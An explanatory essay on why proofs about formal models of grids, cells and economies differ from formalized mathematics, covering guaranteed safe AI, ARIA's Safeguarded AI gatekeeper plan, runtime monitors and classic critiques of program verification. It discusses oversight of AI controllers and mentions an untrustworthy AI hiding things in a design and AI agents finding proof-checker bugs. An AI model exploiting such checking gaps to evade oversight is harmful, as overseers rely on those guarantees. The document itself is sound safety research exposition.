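# Why formal models of physical, biological and social systems differ from formalized mathematics

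## What a proof checks and what a world model must get right

Formalized mathematics is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. A formal model uses the same kind of language to describe a physical, biological or social system, such as a power grid, a living cell or a central bank. A computer checks proofs in the same way for both, but different questions remain afterwards. Once it has accepted a proof about prime numbers, there is little left to doubt except whether the theorem is the one people wanted. With a proof that a power grid will not black out, someone still has to find out whether the real grid behaves like the one in the proof. Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is. The answer matters most to people who hope to make AI systems safe by proving things about them.

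### Proof checkers

A formal language has a fixed grammar that determines whether a given string of symbols is a statement. Some statements are axioms, which a proof may use without argument. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of a proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "if A then B". The last entry is the theorem. A reader can check the proof by comparing symbols, without understanding what A and B are about.

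Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants, and the one that comes up most in this subject is Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel, or proof checker. The kernel rejects bad proofs, so the person or AI that wrote the proof doesn't need to be reliable.

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms in use, so readers need to know which axioms those are. Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, and has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, therefore tells them to print the axioms behind their theorem and check that there are none beyond Lean's three standard ones. A valid proof that uses an extra axiom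 establishes the theorem only where that axiom holds. Proofs about the physical world always depend on extra assumptions of this sort.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems around such proofs. The family of proposals it calls guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how a part of the world behaves and responds to actions. The specification is a formal statement, in the language of the world model, of what must or must not happen. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Ideally this guarantee is a proof; failing that, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

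Some properties can be proved without a world model. An engineer can prove that the software controlling a water tank sends a "close" signal whenever its input reads 900, because that property concerns only the software. But people care whether the tank overflows, and proving that it won't also requires a model of the valves and pipes.

The proof guarantees only that the specification holds if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues build this condition into their definition and separately require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, they want the model to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities. The verifier can prove the conditional guarantee but cannot confirm that the model covers every relevant effect.

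### A tank with a valid proof

A tank holds 1,000 litres. A controller signals the inlet valve to close when the level reaches 900 litres, and closing takes 10 seconds. The specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. The world model's assumptions are that the level starts below 900 litres, water enters only through the valve, inflow never exceeds 5 litres a second, and the valve stays shut once closed.

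Write L(t) for the level at time t, and t₀ for the moment when it reaches 900. Before t₀ the level is below 900. While the valve is closing,

L(t) ≤ 900 + 5(t − t₀) ≤ 900 + 5 × 10 = 950.

After that nothing enters, so the level cannot rise and stays at or below 950 litres, with 50 litres to spare. A proof checker will accept this argument.

Suppose the pump actually delivers 12 litres a second, perhaps because somebody replaced it. In ten seconds it adds 120 litres, bringing the total to 1,020, and 20 litres spill over the rim. The proof is still valid, and the checker will still accept it. The theorem was "if the inflow is at most 5, the level stays at or below 950". The overflow does not contradict it, because the inflow was above 5.

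A more cautious modeller would have set the limit at 12. Under that model, the specification cannot be proved if the valve still closes at 900, so she would have to lower the trigger to 880 or less. The tank would then be safer but hold less water.

### Three places for error

Mistakes can enter through the proof, the specification or the model.

The checker catches errors in the proof, such as multiplying 5 by 10 and getting 40. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker. AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two postmortems from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency that assumes only that the set theory behind it is consistent. A false proof would have to pass all of them, so this source of error is small and shrinking.

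Even when the proof and the model are perfect, the specification can fail to capture what the owner wants. If the owner wants a water supply, a tank that stays empty satisfies "the level never exceeds 1,000 litres" but provides no water. If the owner wants a dry floor, a cracked outlet pipe can soak it without violating the specification.

The inflow of 12 is an error in the model. A theorem of pure mathematics cannot have this kind of error. Lean's definitions determine what its whole numbers are, and those definitions don't describe a physical system, such as a pump, that could behave differently. Specification errors, however, do occur in mathematics.

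### When the formal statement is wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody will ever prove the false statement and somebody will wonder why, but a slip that makes the problem easier is worse.

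*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements in a Google DeepMind repository, documents such a case. Problem 918 on the list of Paul Erdős's questions concerns infinite graphs, which have infinitely many points and lines joining some pairs of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are called ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. The question is whether a graph can have ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ if every set of ℵ₁ of its points, with the lines among them, has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. A 1969 paper by Erdős omits the "at most", and an internal draft in Lean required exactly ℵ₀.

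AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving AI, then found a trivial solution to the draft. Suppose we colour any ℵ₁ points with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, and no two points of that colour are joined. Those points need only one colour, but the draft required infinitely many, so no such graph exists. The argument is correct but does not help answer the question Erdős had in mind. Replacing "=" with "≤" fixed the draft.

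The maintainers have fixed 291 misstatements so far. In 48% of them, the translator got the content of the source wrong, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. Another 35% came from quirks of Lean such as the zero above. Human experts review every entry, but a later audit of 100 statements still found 14 that did not match their sources. Only 3 of the 14 made the claim weaker. Older collections have the same problem, including *miniF2F*, a set of school-level problems for testing provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that a prover gets full credit on *miniF2F* for an oversimplified version of a problem.

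Sometimes it is unclear what a problem's author meant to ask. An AI solved Erdős's problem 124 in November 2025, and Nguyễn (2025) opened a discussion titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, commented there that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem and that the AI had solved the easier one. Erdős may have miswritten that version, though Bloom called this pure speculation.

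No program can take over this part of the checking completely. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. In practice, mathematicians prove small test facts about each new definition and have provers try to prove both a statement and its negation, since a suspiciously easy proof of either usually exposes a misstatement. For a famous conjecture, they agree on the wording beforehand. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) could certify an AI-written proof within a day partly because experts had already vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it.

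Longer statements are harder to check by reading. The Xena post mentions a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. A patient expert could still read them all, whereas no one could have learned the pump's flow rate by reading.

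### Kinds of uncertainty

People who build world models are unsure about several different things, and the remedies differ.

Chance is variation that the model describes with probabilities. Suppose the pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surging past 10 litres a second during each filling, and only a surge can cause an overflow. A proof then cannot show that the tank never overflows, but it can show that the probability of an overflow is at most 1 in 10,000 per filling.

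An unknown parameter has a fixed value that nobody has determined. The pump's maximum flow rate, for example, might be anywhere from 4 to 12 litres a second. It is the same for every filling, and someone with a flow meter could measure it in an afternoon.

A model has the wrong structure when its equations have the wrong form, whatever numbers go into them. Suppose the engineer has correctly measured the inflow at 8 litres a second. If the valve closes in 10 seconds, the level peaks at 980 litres, which is fine. But this valve closes against the current and needs 13 seconds at that flow, so 104 litres arrive and the total reaches 1,004. The model wrongly treats the closing time as a constant, and a better flow meter would not reveal the mistake. Model error is any difference between what can happen in the model and what can happen in the world, so it includes both wrong parameters and wrong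 structure.

An unknown unknown is a possibility for which the model has no variable or event. In the tank model, water enters only through the valve. If someone leaves the real tank's hatch open in a rainstorm, rain also gets in, and the model assigns this no probability at all. No calculation inside the model can reveal the omission.

The tank's model treated the inflow as nondeterministic. It allowed every rate from 0 to 5 without assigning probabilities, and safety had to hold for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way, by listing a set of things people might do and verifying the specification against all of them. They doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly.

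They also give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Suppose that at each time step the model goes wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. A specification proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a thousand gives a guarantee of about 37%, and an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%. The hard part is estimating ε, which is itself a claim about the world, and someone who left the hatch out of the model will probably also overlook it when estimating ε.

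### Why the question matters now

For decades, the proofs were the obstacle. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation. That has changed quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) mention an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. According to Langley, proofs suit automation so well partly because their content hardly matters once the statement is right, as long as a proof exists. An AI can try anything, and the proof checker rejects the attempts that fail.

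Under some safety proposals, AI would do the same for world models. Engineers can model an aircraft controller's surroundings by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for ecosystems or the world economy. One of their suggestions is to have language models write these world models as probabilistic programs, which human experts could then audit. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. A proof kernel cannot check whether a program describes the economy correctly.

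## The view that the difference is one of degree

The people most hopeful about world models think a proof about a power grid starts from assumptions about the grid much as a theorem starts from axioms. They include David Dalrymple, who set up the British research programme Safeguarded AI; Nora Ammann, who now runs it; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk since the 2000s. All four worked on the proposal for guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues. They don't dispute that no kernel can check whether a model fits the world, or that assumptions about the grid need far more checking than axioms. But they think people can make those assumptions explicit, keep them short and test them hard, and that a conclusion that follows from them then deserves as much trust as the science behind it.

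### Short theories

Dalrymple made the case at length in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. For hundreds of years, he argues, scientists have expected the right explanation to be fairly short, and this has worked well. But in engineering, a graphics chip has billions of components and no short description. He therefore expects the best solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, to be too complicated for anyone to read. A proof checker can verify the proofs, so people would have to read only the underlying scientific assumptions. He thinks many thousands of scientists could just about manage to audit these with AI's help.

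He adds that physicists have tested their theories at energies and lengths many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects infrastructure. A collision in the Large Hadron Collider involves more than a trillion times the energy of a chemical bond. Any undiscovered physics is therefore unlikely to affect a substation. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about quantum gravity and suggest that, as a precaution, the specification can require the system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

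But a model needs more than short laws. The overflow in the tank example was consistent with the laws of physics. It happened because somebody had fitted a bigger pump, and no physical theory, however well tested, contains that fact. A model of a power grid needs thousands of such facts, about which lines exist and how much each can carry, and these facts change. Dalrymple concedes a different gap, that some of the theories are not yet in a form that anyone can feasibly compute with.

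In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro stress that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what mathematics or physics rules out. Engineers can also choose to build systems with properties that are easy to prove. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof covers the machine and its list, so it doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary sequence would do to a human body, though a biosafety board still has to get the list right. Dalrymple gives the similar example of a robot factory that provably makes protective masks and nothing else. He also describes tasks specified so tightly that only one answer is correct, which leaves an untrustworthy AI no room to hide anything in its design. He estimates that such tasks make up 5 to 12% of GDP.

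### Proofs instead of forecasts

Dalrymple distinguishes a model of the world from a simulator, which produces one possible future after another. The kind of model he wants supports proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", and such a proof doesn't require predicting where any hurricane will be. He argues that people confuse the two when they object, as they often do, that a model of the world must be hopeless because nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead.

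A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows how this can work. Give it two light rods, each a metre long, with a one-kilogram weight at the end of each. Hold both rods out horizontally and let go. The motion is chaotic, and after a minute or so no practical measurement of the starting position would let anyone forecast where the weights are. Their total energy is easy to bound, however. Between the starting position and the lowest possible one, the upper weight falls one metre and the lower weight two, which releases 3 × 9.81 ≈ 29.4 joules. Even if all of that went into the lower weight, its speed v would satisfy

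½ × 1 × v² ≤ 29.4, so v ≤ 7.7 metres a second.

This holds at every moment, as long as nobody pushes the pendulum. Dalrymple means arguments of this type when he talks about bounding the energy in a system and then the probability of a large fluctuation. Not every safety question has a conserved quantity like this, and nobody has published the hurricane proof.

Neural networks can still help in this scheme. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, are short but very hard to solve. If a neural network proposes a solution, a program can substitute it into the equations and measure how far the two sides disagree. Even a small disagreement can lead to a large error in the solution, because errors can grow over time, so the proof must also bound that growth. The conclusion depends on the equations and the proof, so nobody has to trust the network.

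### Sound abstraction

A model of every atom in a pumping station would be useless, so modellers merge detailed states into coarser ones. Dalrymple and colleagues define when this is safe and call the result a sound abstraction.

Suppose a station has ten pumps, each either working or broken, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 detailed states. In any hour, each working pump breaks with probability 1%, independently of the others, and stays broken. The station fails once five pumps have broken.

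Call the set of detailed states X. The detailed dynamics, f, takes each state to a probability distribution over the states an hour later. Call the smaller set of abstract states A. A relation, a, links each detailed state to the abstract state or states that can stand for it, and the abstract dynamics, g, describes how abstract states change. The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ≼ a ; g

where the semicolon means "followed by". On the left, the real station runs for an hour and the modeller then abstracts the result. On the right, she abstracts first and then runs the model for an hour. The right-hand side has to allow everything that the left-hand side can produce.

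Suppose the abstract state records only how many pumps have broken, which leaves 11 states. Every arrangement with three broken pumps has the same chance of having four an hour later, so g can give exact probabilities despite the merging.

Merging the states further leaves only two, "running" (up to four pumps broken) and "failed" (five or more). The chance that a running station fails within the hour depends on how many pumps are already broken, which this model no longer records. With no pumps broken, the chance is about 2 in 100 million. With four broken, the station fails if any of the other six breaks, which has probability 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. A sound two-state model has to allow the whole range up to 5.9%, because using an average, say 1%, would rule out something the station can do.

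The formula in the paper gives each abstract state a single probability distribution, so a model with a range needs g to return a set of distributions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a modelling language that can do this by combining probability with nondeterminism.

A safety proof in a sound model carries over to the detailed one. If the model never allows a failure probability above p, the station's failure probability can't exceed p. Merging states loosens the bound. For a station that starts with all ten pumps working, the 11-state model gives a 0.13% chance of failure within ten hours, while the two-state model shows only that the chance is at most 45%. Both figures depend on f being right. If one lightning strike can take out all ten pumps, f is wrong about the station, and even a sound abstraction of f will be wrong about it too.

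### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design. |
| 1 | A simulator trained on data, whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models. People can test whether it gives enough weight to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. |
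| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly written with AI's help, which human experts audit in full. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Level 5 sounds absurd, but it suits specifications that concern only the software, such as the tank controller's "close" signal.

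The paper says engineers can reach Level 4 or 5 by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. It places models written by language models at Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how much of the result people audit. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. This ranking is probably the clearest statement of the view that the difference is one of degree, because it puts an opaque simulator and a theorem on the same scale. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is large, however. A Level 3 model is as good as its auditors' judgement, much of which Level 4 replaces with proof, and the paper predicts that this will take immense computation.

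The paper resorts to nondeterminism to model people, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. If two control-room operators can each take any of three actions, the verifier checks all nine combinations, so nobody has to know which are likely. Each action may itself involve chance. The model stays readable, but the guarantee no longer holds if an operator takes a fourth action.

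The authors also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model in this way. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least writes them down, which seems right. Their further argument, that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate enough models are possible, is less convincing. A model good enough for carrying out one dangerous plan need not cover all the others that a safety strategy has to rule out.

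### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Merging states doesn't help enough when a system has many parts. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids listing them. An engineer proves a property of each component separately, assuming that its neighbours stay within stated bounds, and then checks that the neighbours' own guarantees imply those bounds.

Imagine two tanks that feed each other. If tank A receives at most 3 litres a second, it sends out at most 5. If tank B receives at most 5, it sends back at most 3. It's tempting to conclude that both flows stay within bounds for ever, but the argument so far is circular. Each tank behaves if the other does, which is also consistent with both misbehaving. Time breaks the circle. Write A(t) for "tank A's outflow is within its bound at second t", and B(t) likewise for tank B. The engineer proves

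- A(0) and B(0), so that both flows start within bounds;
- if B(t), then A(t + 1);
- if A(t), then B(t + 1).

Both bounds then hold at second 1, therefore at second 2, and so on. Neither proof had to look inside the other tank.

Dalrymple expects a very capable AI to build arguments of this sort across several scales at once. In his 2024 thesis, he wanted models from different fields to connect in a similar way, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand in a power-grid model. Work on the mathematics has begun. *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (Myers, 2025) treats the certification of coupled systems in general algebraic terms. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) applies the idea to Lyapunov functions, a standard tool for proving stability. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a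 number, rather like stored energy, that never rises as the system runs.

The method covers only the connections that somebody has written down. If both tanks take their power from a cable that is missing from the model, one fault can break both guarantees at once.

### From colliding particles to fluids

Level 4 needs proofs that connect one scale of physics to the next. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that scientists treat fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and so on. Scientists mostly justify these steps by experiment and approximation. The best example of a proof is in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2025), where Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws for colliding particles. David Hilbert had asked for a derivation like this in 1900, as part of a call to axiomatize physics.

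The proof starts with a large number of identical hard spheres in a box. The spheres fly in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. The proof then has two stages.

In the first, the number of spheres N goes to infinity while their diameter ε shrinks to zero. In three dimensions, N × ε² is held fixed, which keeps the average distance between collisions the same. In the limit, the density of particles at each position and velocity obeys an equation Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down in 1872. Oscar Lanford proved this in 1975, but only for a fraction of the average time between collisions. Boltzmann's equation treats two particles that are about to collide as statistically independent, but over longer times they may already have affected each other, directly or through other particles. Deng, Hani and Ma showed that such histories contribute too little to matter for as long as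 Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution.

In the second stage, collisions become more and more frequent, and Boltzmann's equation turns into the equations of fluid mechanics. Depending on the scaling, these are the Euler equations for a compressible gas or the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid with heat flow. Other mathematicians had already worked out much of this stage.

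This settles the part of Hilbert's problem that goes from Newton's laws through Boltzmann's equation to the equations of fluids, but the idealizations are severe. Real molecules, unlike the spheres in the model, attract each other and obey quantum mechanics. A sphere that leaves the box on one side comes back on the other. The gas also becomes infinitely thin, because each time the spheres' diameter is halved, their number quadruples and their total volume halves. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations for water, but this derivation does not cover water or any other liquid.

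The result is also not a sound abstraction in the strict sense, because it describes only what almost all starting arrangements do. If someone could reverse every particle's velocity in a gas that has spread out, the gas would contract again, which no ordinary fluid does. A sound model would have to allow for that, if only with a tiny probability. A theorem about a limit also doesn't by itself give the size of the error for an actual litre of air.

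The case supports the view in one respect, because a large-scale law does follow from a small-scale one, though proving this for an idealized gas took 125 years. Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that proofs have since become much easier to produce. But AI has not obviously made it easier to choose idealizations that a real system satisfies.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this view with £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis set out the plan for a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would audit both. An AI would then search for a proof that a controller meets the specification, and nobody would deploy the controller until a proof checker accepted the proof. One sample specification requires the AI to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone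 who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

Dalrymple framed the work as a challenge to sceptics, including those who think nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. He wanted a system demonstrated by the end of the work in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. The system had to outperform existing operations and be more robust, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

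The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He saw little point in paying a team to develop machine-learning abilities that would soon arrive anyway, so ARIA stopped the selection process for that part of the programme. His leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. He gave two reasons for the new focus. AI was going to change society sooner than he had planned for, so the programme needed results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology. He also wanted a toolkit that lets people properly oversee AI systems as they begin to carry out long, complex research tasks by themselves.

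Ammann then took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Her own thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. She also drops the hope of a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient. She starts with cybersecurity, where she can point to an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Energy, transport and medical devices will follow as the tools mature.

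She is more cautious about climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy. The evidence there is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, and she writes that this may require shifting the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could reveal that a hospital model assumes 2,000 infections in a week when the epidemic model feeding it predicts 10,000, but it could not show that either number is right. This concession comes from inside the programme and concerns exactly the systems for which Dalrymple and colleagues had already doubted that hand-built models would be accurate enough.

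The change of course is weaker evidence than it may seem. Neither director reports trying and failing to model a power grid, and the reasons they give mostly concern the pace of AI progress. But it does mean that the programme's first results will come from software, which is already close to a mathematical object, so success there would be little evidence that cells or central banks can be modelled in the same way.

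### The theory document

The programme's theorists were also to write one long account of how to build and combine models of all these kinds. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, describes a planned 300-page "thesis" by David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others, due by September 2026. In his interview, Dalrymple also said he expected it that month. On 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed a dissertation-length document as the "intended output" of the theory work. That wording had been on the site for months, so it doesn't prove the text was unfinished, but there was no public sign of a finished version.

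Earlier papers show roughly what it should contain. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, present the framework that Baez singles out as a source of its ideas. They treat a system as something with an interface for interacting with other systems, and they give general rules for connecting systems and comparing them. These rules cover several kinds of model that usually have separate literatures. One is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, much as parts move through a factory. Another is the Moore machine, which updates an internal state in response to inputs and produces an output from that state.

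Some of the programme's researchers have begun to try such languages on industrial cases. A programme notebook hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch uses an extended Petri net to represent an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. These examples show that one language can express very different systems. Checking whether the models match the real trucks would still require observing the trucks. Dalrymple expects the first useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

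## The view that the difference is one of kind

Critics of this approach agree that someone has to observe the real trucks, but they think observing is a different activity from proving, and that better proofs do not reduce the need for it. A mathematician's definition settles what a prime number is, but a modeller's definition of a truck fleet applies only to the fleet in the model. The real fleet existed before the model and may behave differently. Assumptions about it can therefore be false in a way that axioms cannot, and no proof can show whether they are.

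The argument is much older than guaranteed safe AI. People who use it today often combine several claims that its first proponents made separately, and the replies to those claims differ.

### A radar station and the moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the report doubted it because Khrushchev was in New York, the system was new, and relations were not especially tense. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated.

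Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the software correct would not have helped. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, was writing for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war. He pointed out that programmers start from a model of the problem, that any model leaves most things out, and that they write both the program and the specification in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that whatever obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but it does not account for anything missing from the model, such as the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

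Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logicians have a precise theory of how the computer relates to the model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world, and little agreement on what one would look like. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because its subject matter is itself a world of models. Simulation doesn't solve it, because programmers build the simulator from the same model, so a simulated Soviet attack would not have included a moonrise.

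Sound abstraction does not supply the theory Smith was missing, because the condition f ; a ≼ a ; g compares a coarse model, g, with a more detailed model, f, and not with the world. After soundness is proved, somebody still has to check f against the world, though the proof is progress when f is well-tested physics.

Smith also doubted that anyone could write down everything a specification relies on. His example was a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer might put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down or unplug it. In each case the manufacturer would blame the customer, so the contract also has to describe proper use, and the list of conditions has no obvious end.

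Smith noted that people who act on a model often find out how good it was, provided they can sense the result and survive the mistake. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI rely on this when they add a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. A monitor with a flow meter would have detected 12 litres a second entering a tank whose model allowed only 5. But a monitor can't react to anything its sensors don't measure, and the fallback has to work in time. Smith was worried about missile defence, where nobody could run a realistic test and people might not survive the first mistake.

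### Programs as physical causes

Smith's gap lies between the computer and its surroundings, but the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that there is also one inside the computer. He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical machine, and what the machine does depends on its circuits, which people can know about only from experience. Even a program that sorts a list and controls nothing has this problem. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of verifying programs is "not even a theoretical possibility".

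Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one. Hoare had written that people can in principle work out everything a program will do by pure deduction from its text.

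The logician Jon Barwise tried to resolve this dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He quoted Hoare's sentence, and a reader wrote in to say that the quotation had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring them settles little. If "environment" means the computer's actual surroundings, Fetzer is right and nobody can prove what the program will do. If it means a mathematical model of them, a proof is possible but only as useful as the model is accurate. Barwise called the underlying mistake, confusing a model with the thing it models, the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought mathematicians do this harmlessly while they work on a proof but have to distinguish the two again afterwards. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, suggests calling the mathematical object a "program" and what runs on a machine "code", which would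 have prevented much of the quarrel.

Barwise accepted the limits Fetzer described but not his pessimism, since the same limits apply to all applied mathematics. Engineers understand computers fairly well because they build them, so models of computers are better than most. Lawrence Paulson, who works on verification himself, argues similarly in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that Fetzer's argument counts only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, the configurations that the proof doesn't cover, and whether verified functions do what people expected.

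These replies defeat Fetzer's conclusion, because a proof can be very useful without certainty about the chip. But they depend on how good our models of computers are, and that quality doesn't carry over to models of hospitals. Barwise conceded that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling a system's users and surroundings. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later took almost exactly Smith's position. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

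### Open systems

In the early 1990s, American agencies used computer models of groundwater to judge whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Modellers described such models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that neither word was justified.

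"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) argues that people can demonstrate that a proposition is true only in a closed system, where nothing outside can interfere. A proof in pure mathematics is closed because its symbols have fixed meanings. A groundwater model is open, since geologists measure the rock at a few points and have to guess the rest. The model also averages over blocks that may be kilometres wide, although the water moves through pores. More measurement helps only up to a point, because enough boreholes would change the flow, and geologists would have to dig up all the rock to know it perfectly.

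Their next point is that a good fit to the data proves less than it seems to. Groundwater obeys a simple law,

q = K × i,

where q is the flow through each square metre, i is the slope of the water table and K measures how easily the rock lets water through. Suppose that wells show a slope of 0.01. A modeller sets K at 1 metre a day, which gives a flow of 0.01 metres a day. If pores make up a fifth of the rock, the water itself moves five times as fast, at 0.05 metres a day, and takes 100 years to reach a village 1,825 metres away.

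Now suppose that K and the flow are both really twice as large. The slope is still 0.01, so the model matches every well perfectly, but the water reaches the village in 50 years. The modeller's two errors cancel in the data but not in the prediction. Oreskes and colleagues warn that there is often no way to know that this has happened. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later. None of the predictions was accurate, although several of the models had matched past data well. The sample is small and the models are old.

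A defender of world models can answer part of this with a bound. If the modeller accepts that K could be anything from 0.5 to 2 metres a day, she can say that the water will take at least 50 years, which is true in both cases. She no longer has to choose between models that fit equally well. But she still has to assume that the real K lies in her range and that the rock has no crack that lets water bypass it.

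The rest of the argument implies that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues say themselves, so it can't be a special objection to models of aquifers or power grids. They add that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree, and that passing more varied tests justifies more trust in it. Dalrymple could accept nearly all of this. Proof still differs in kind from confirmation, while well-confirmed models differ in degree from poorly confirmed ones. The difference in degree matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model of a grid.

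### Shielded arrangements

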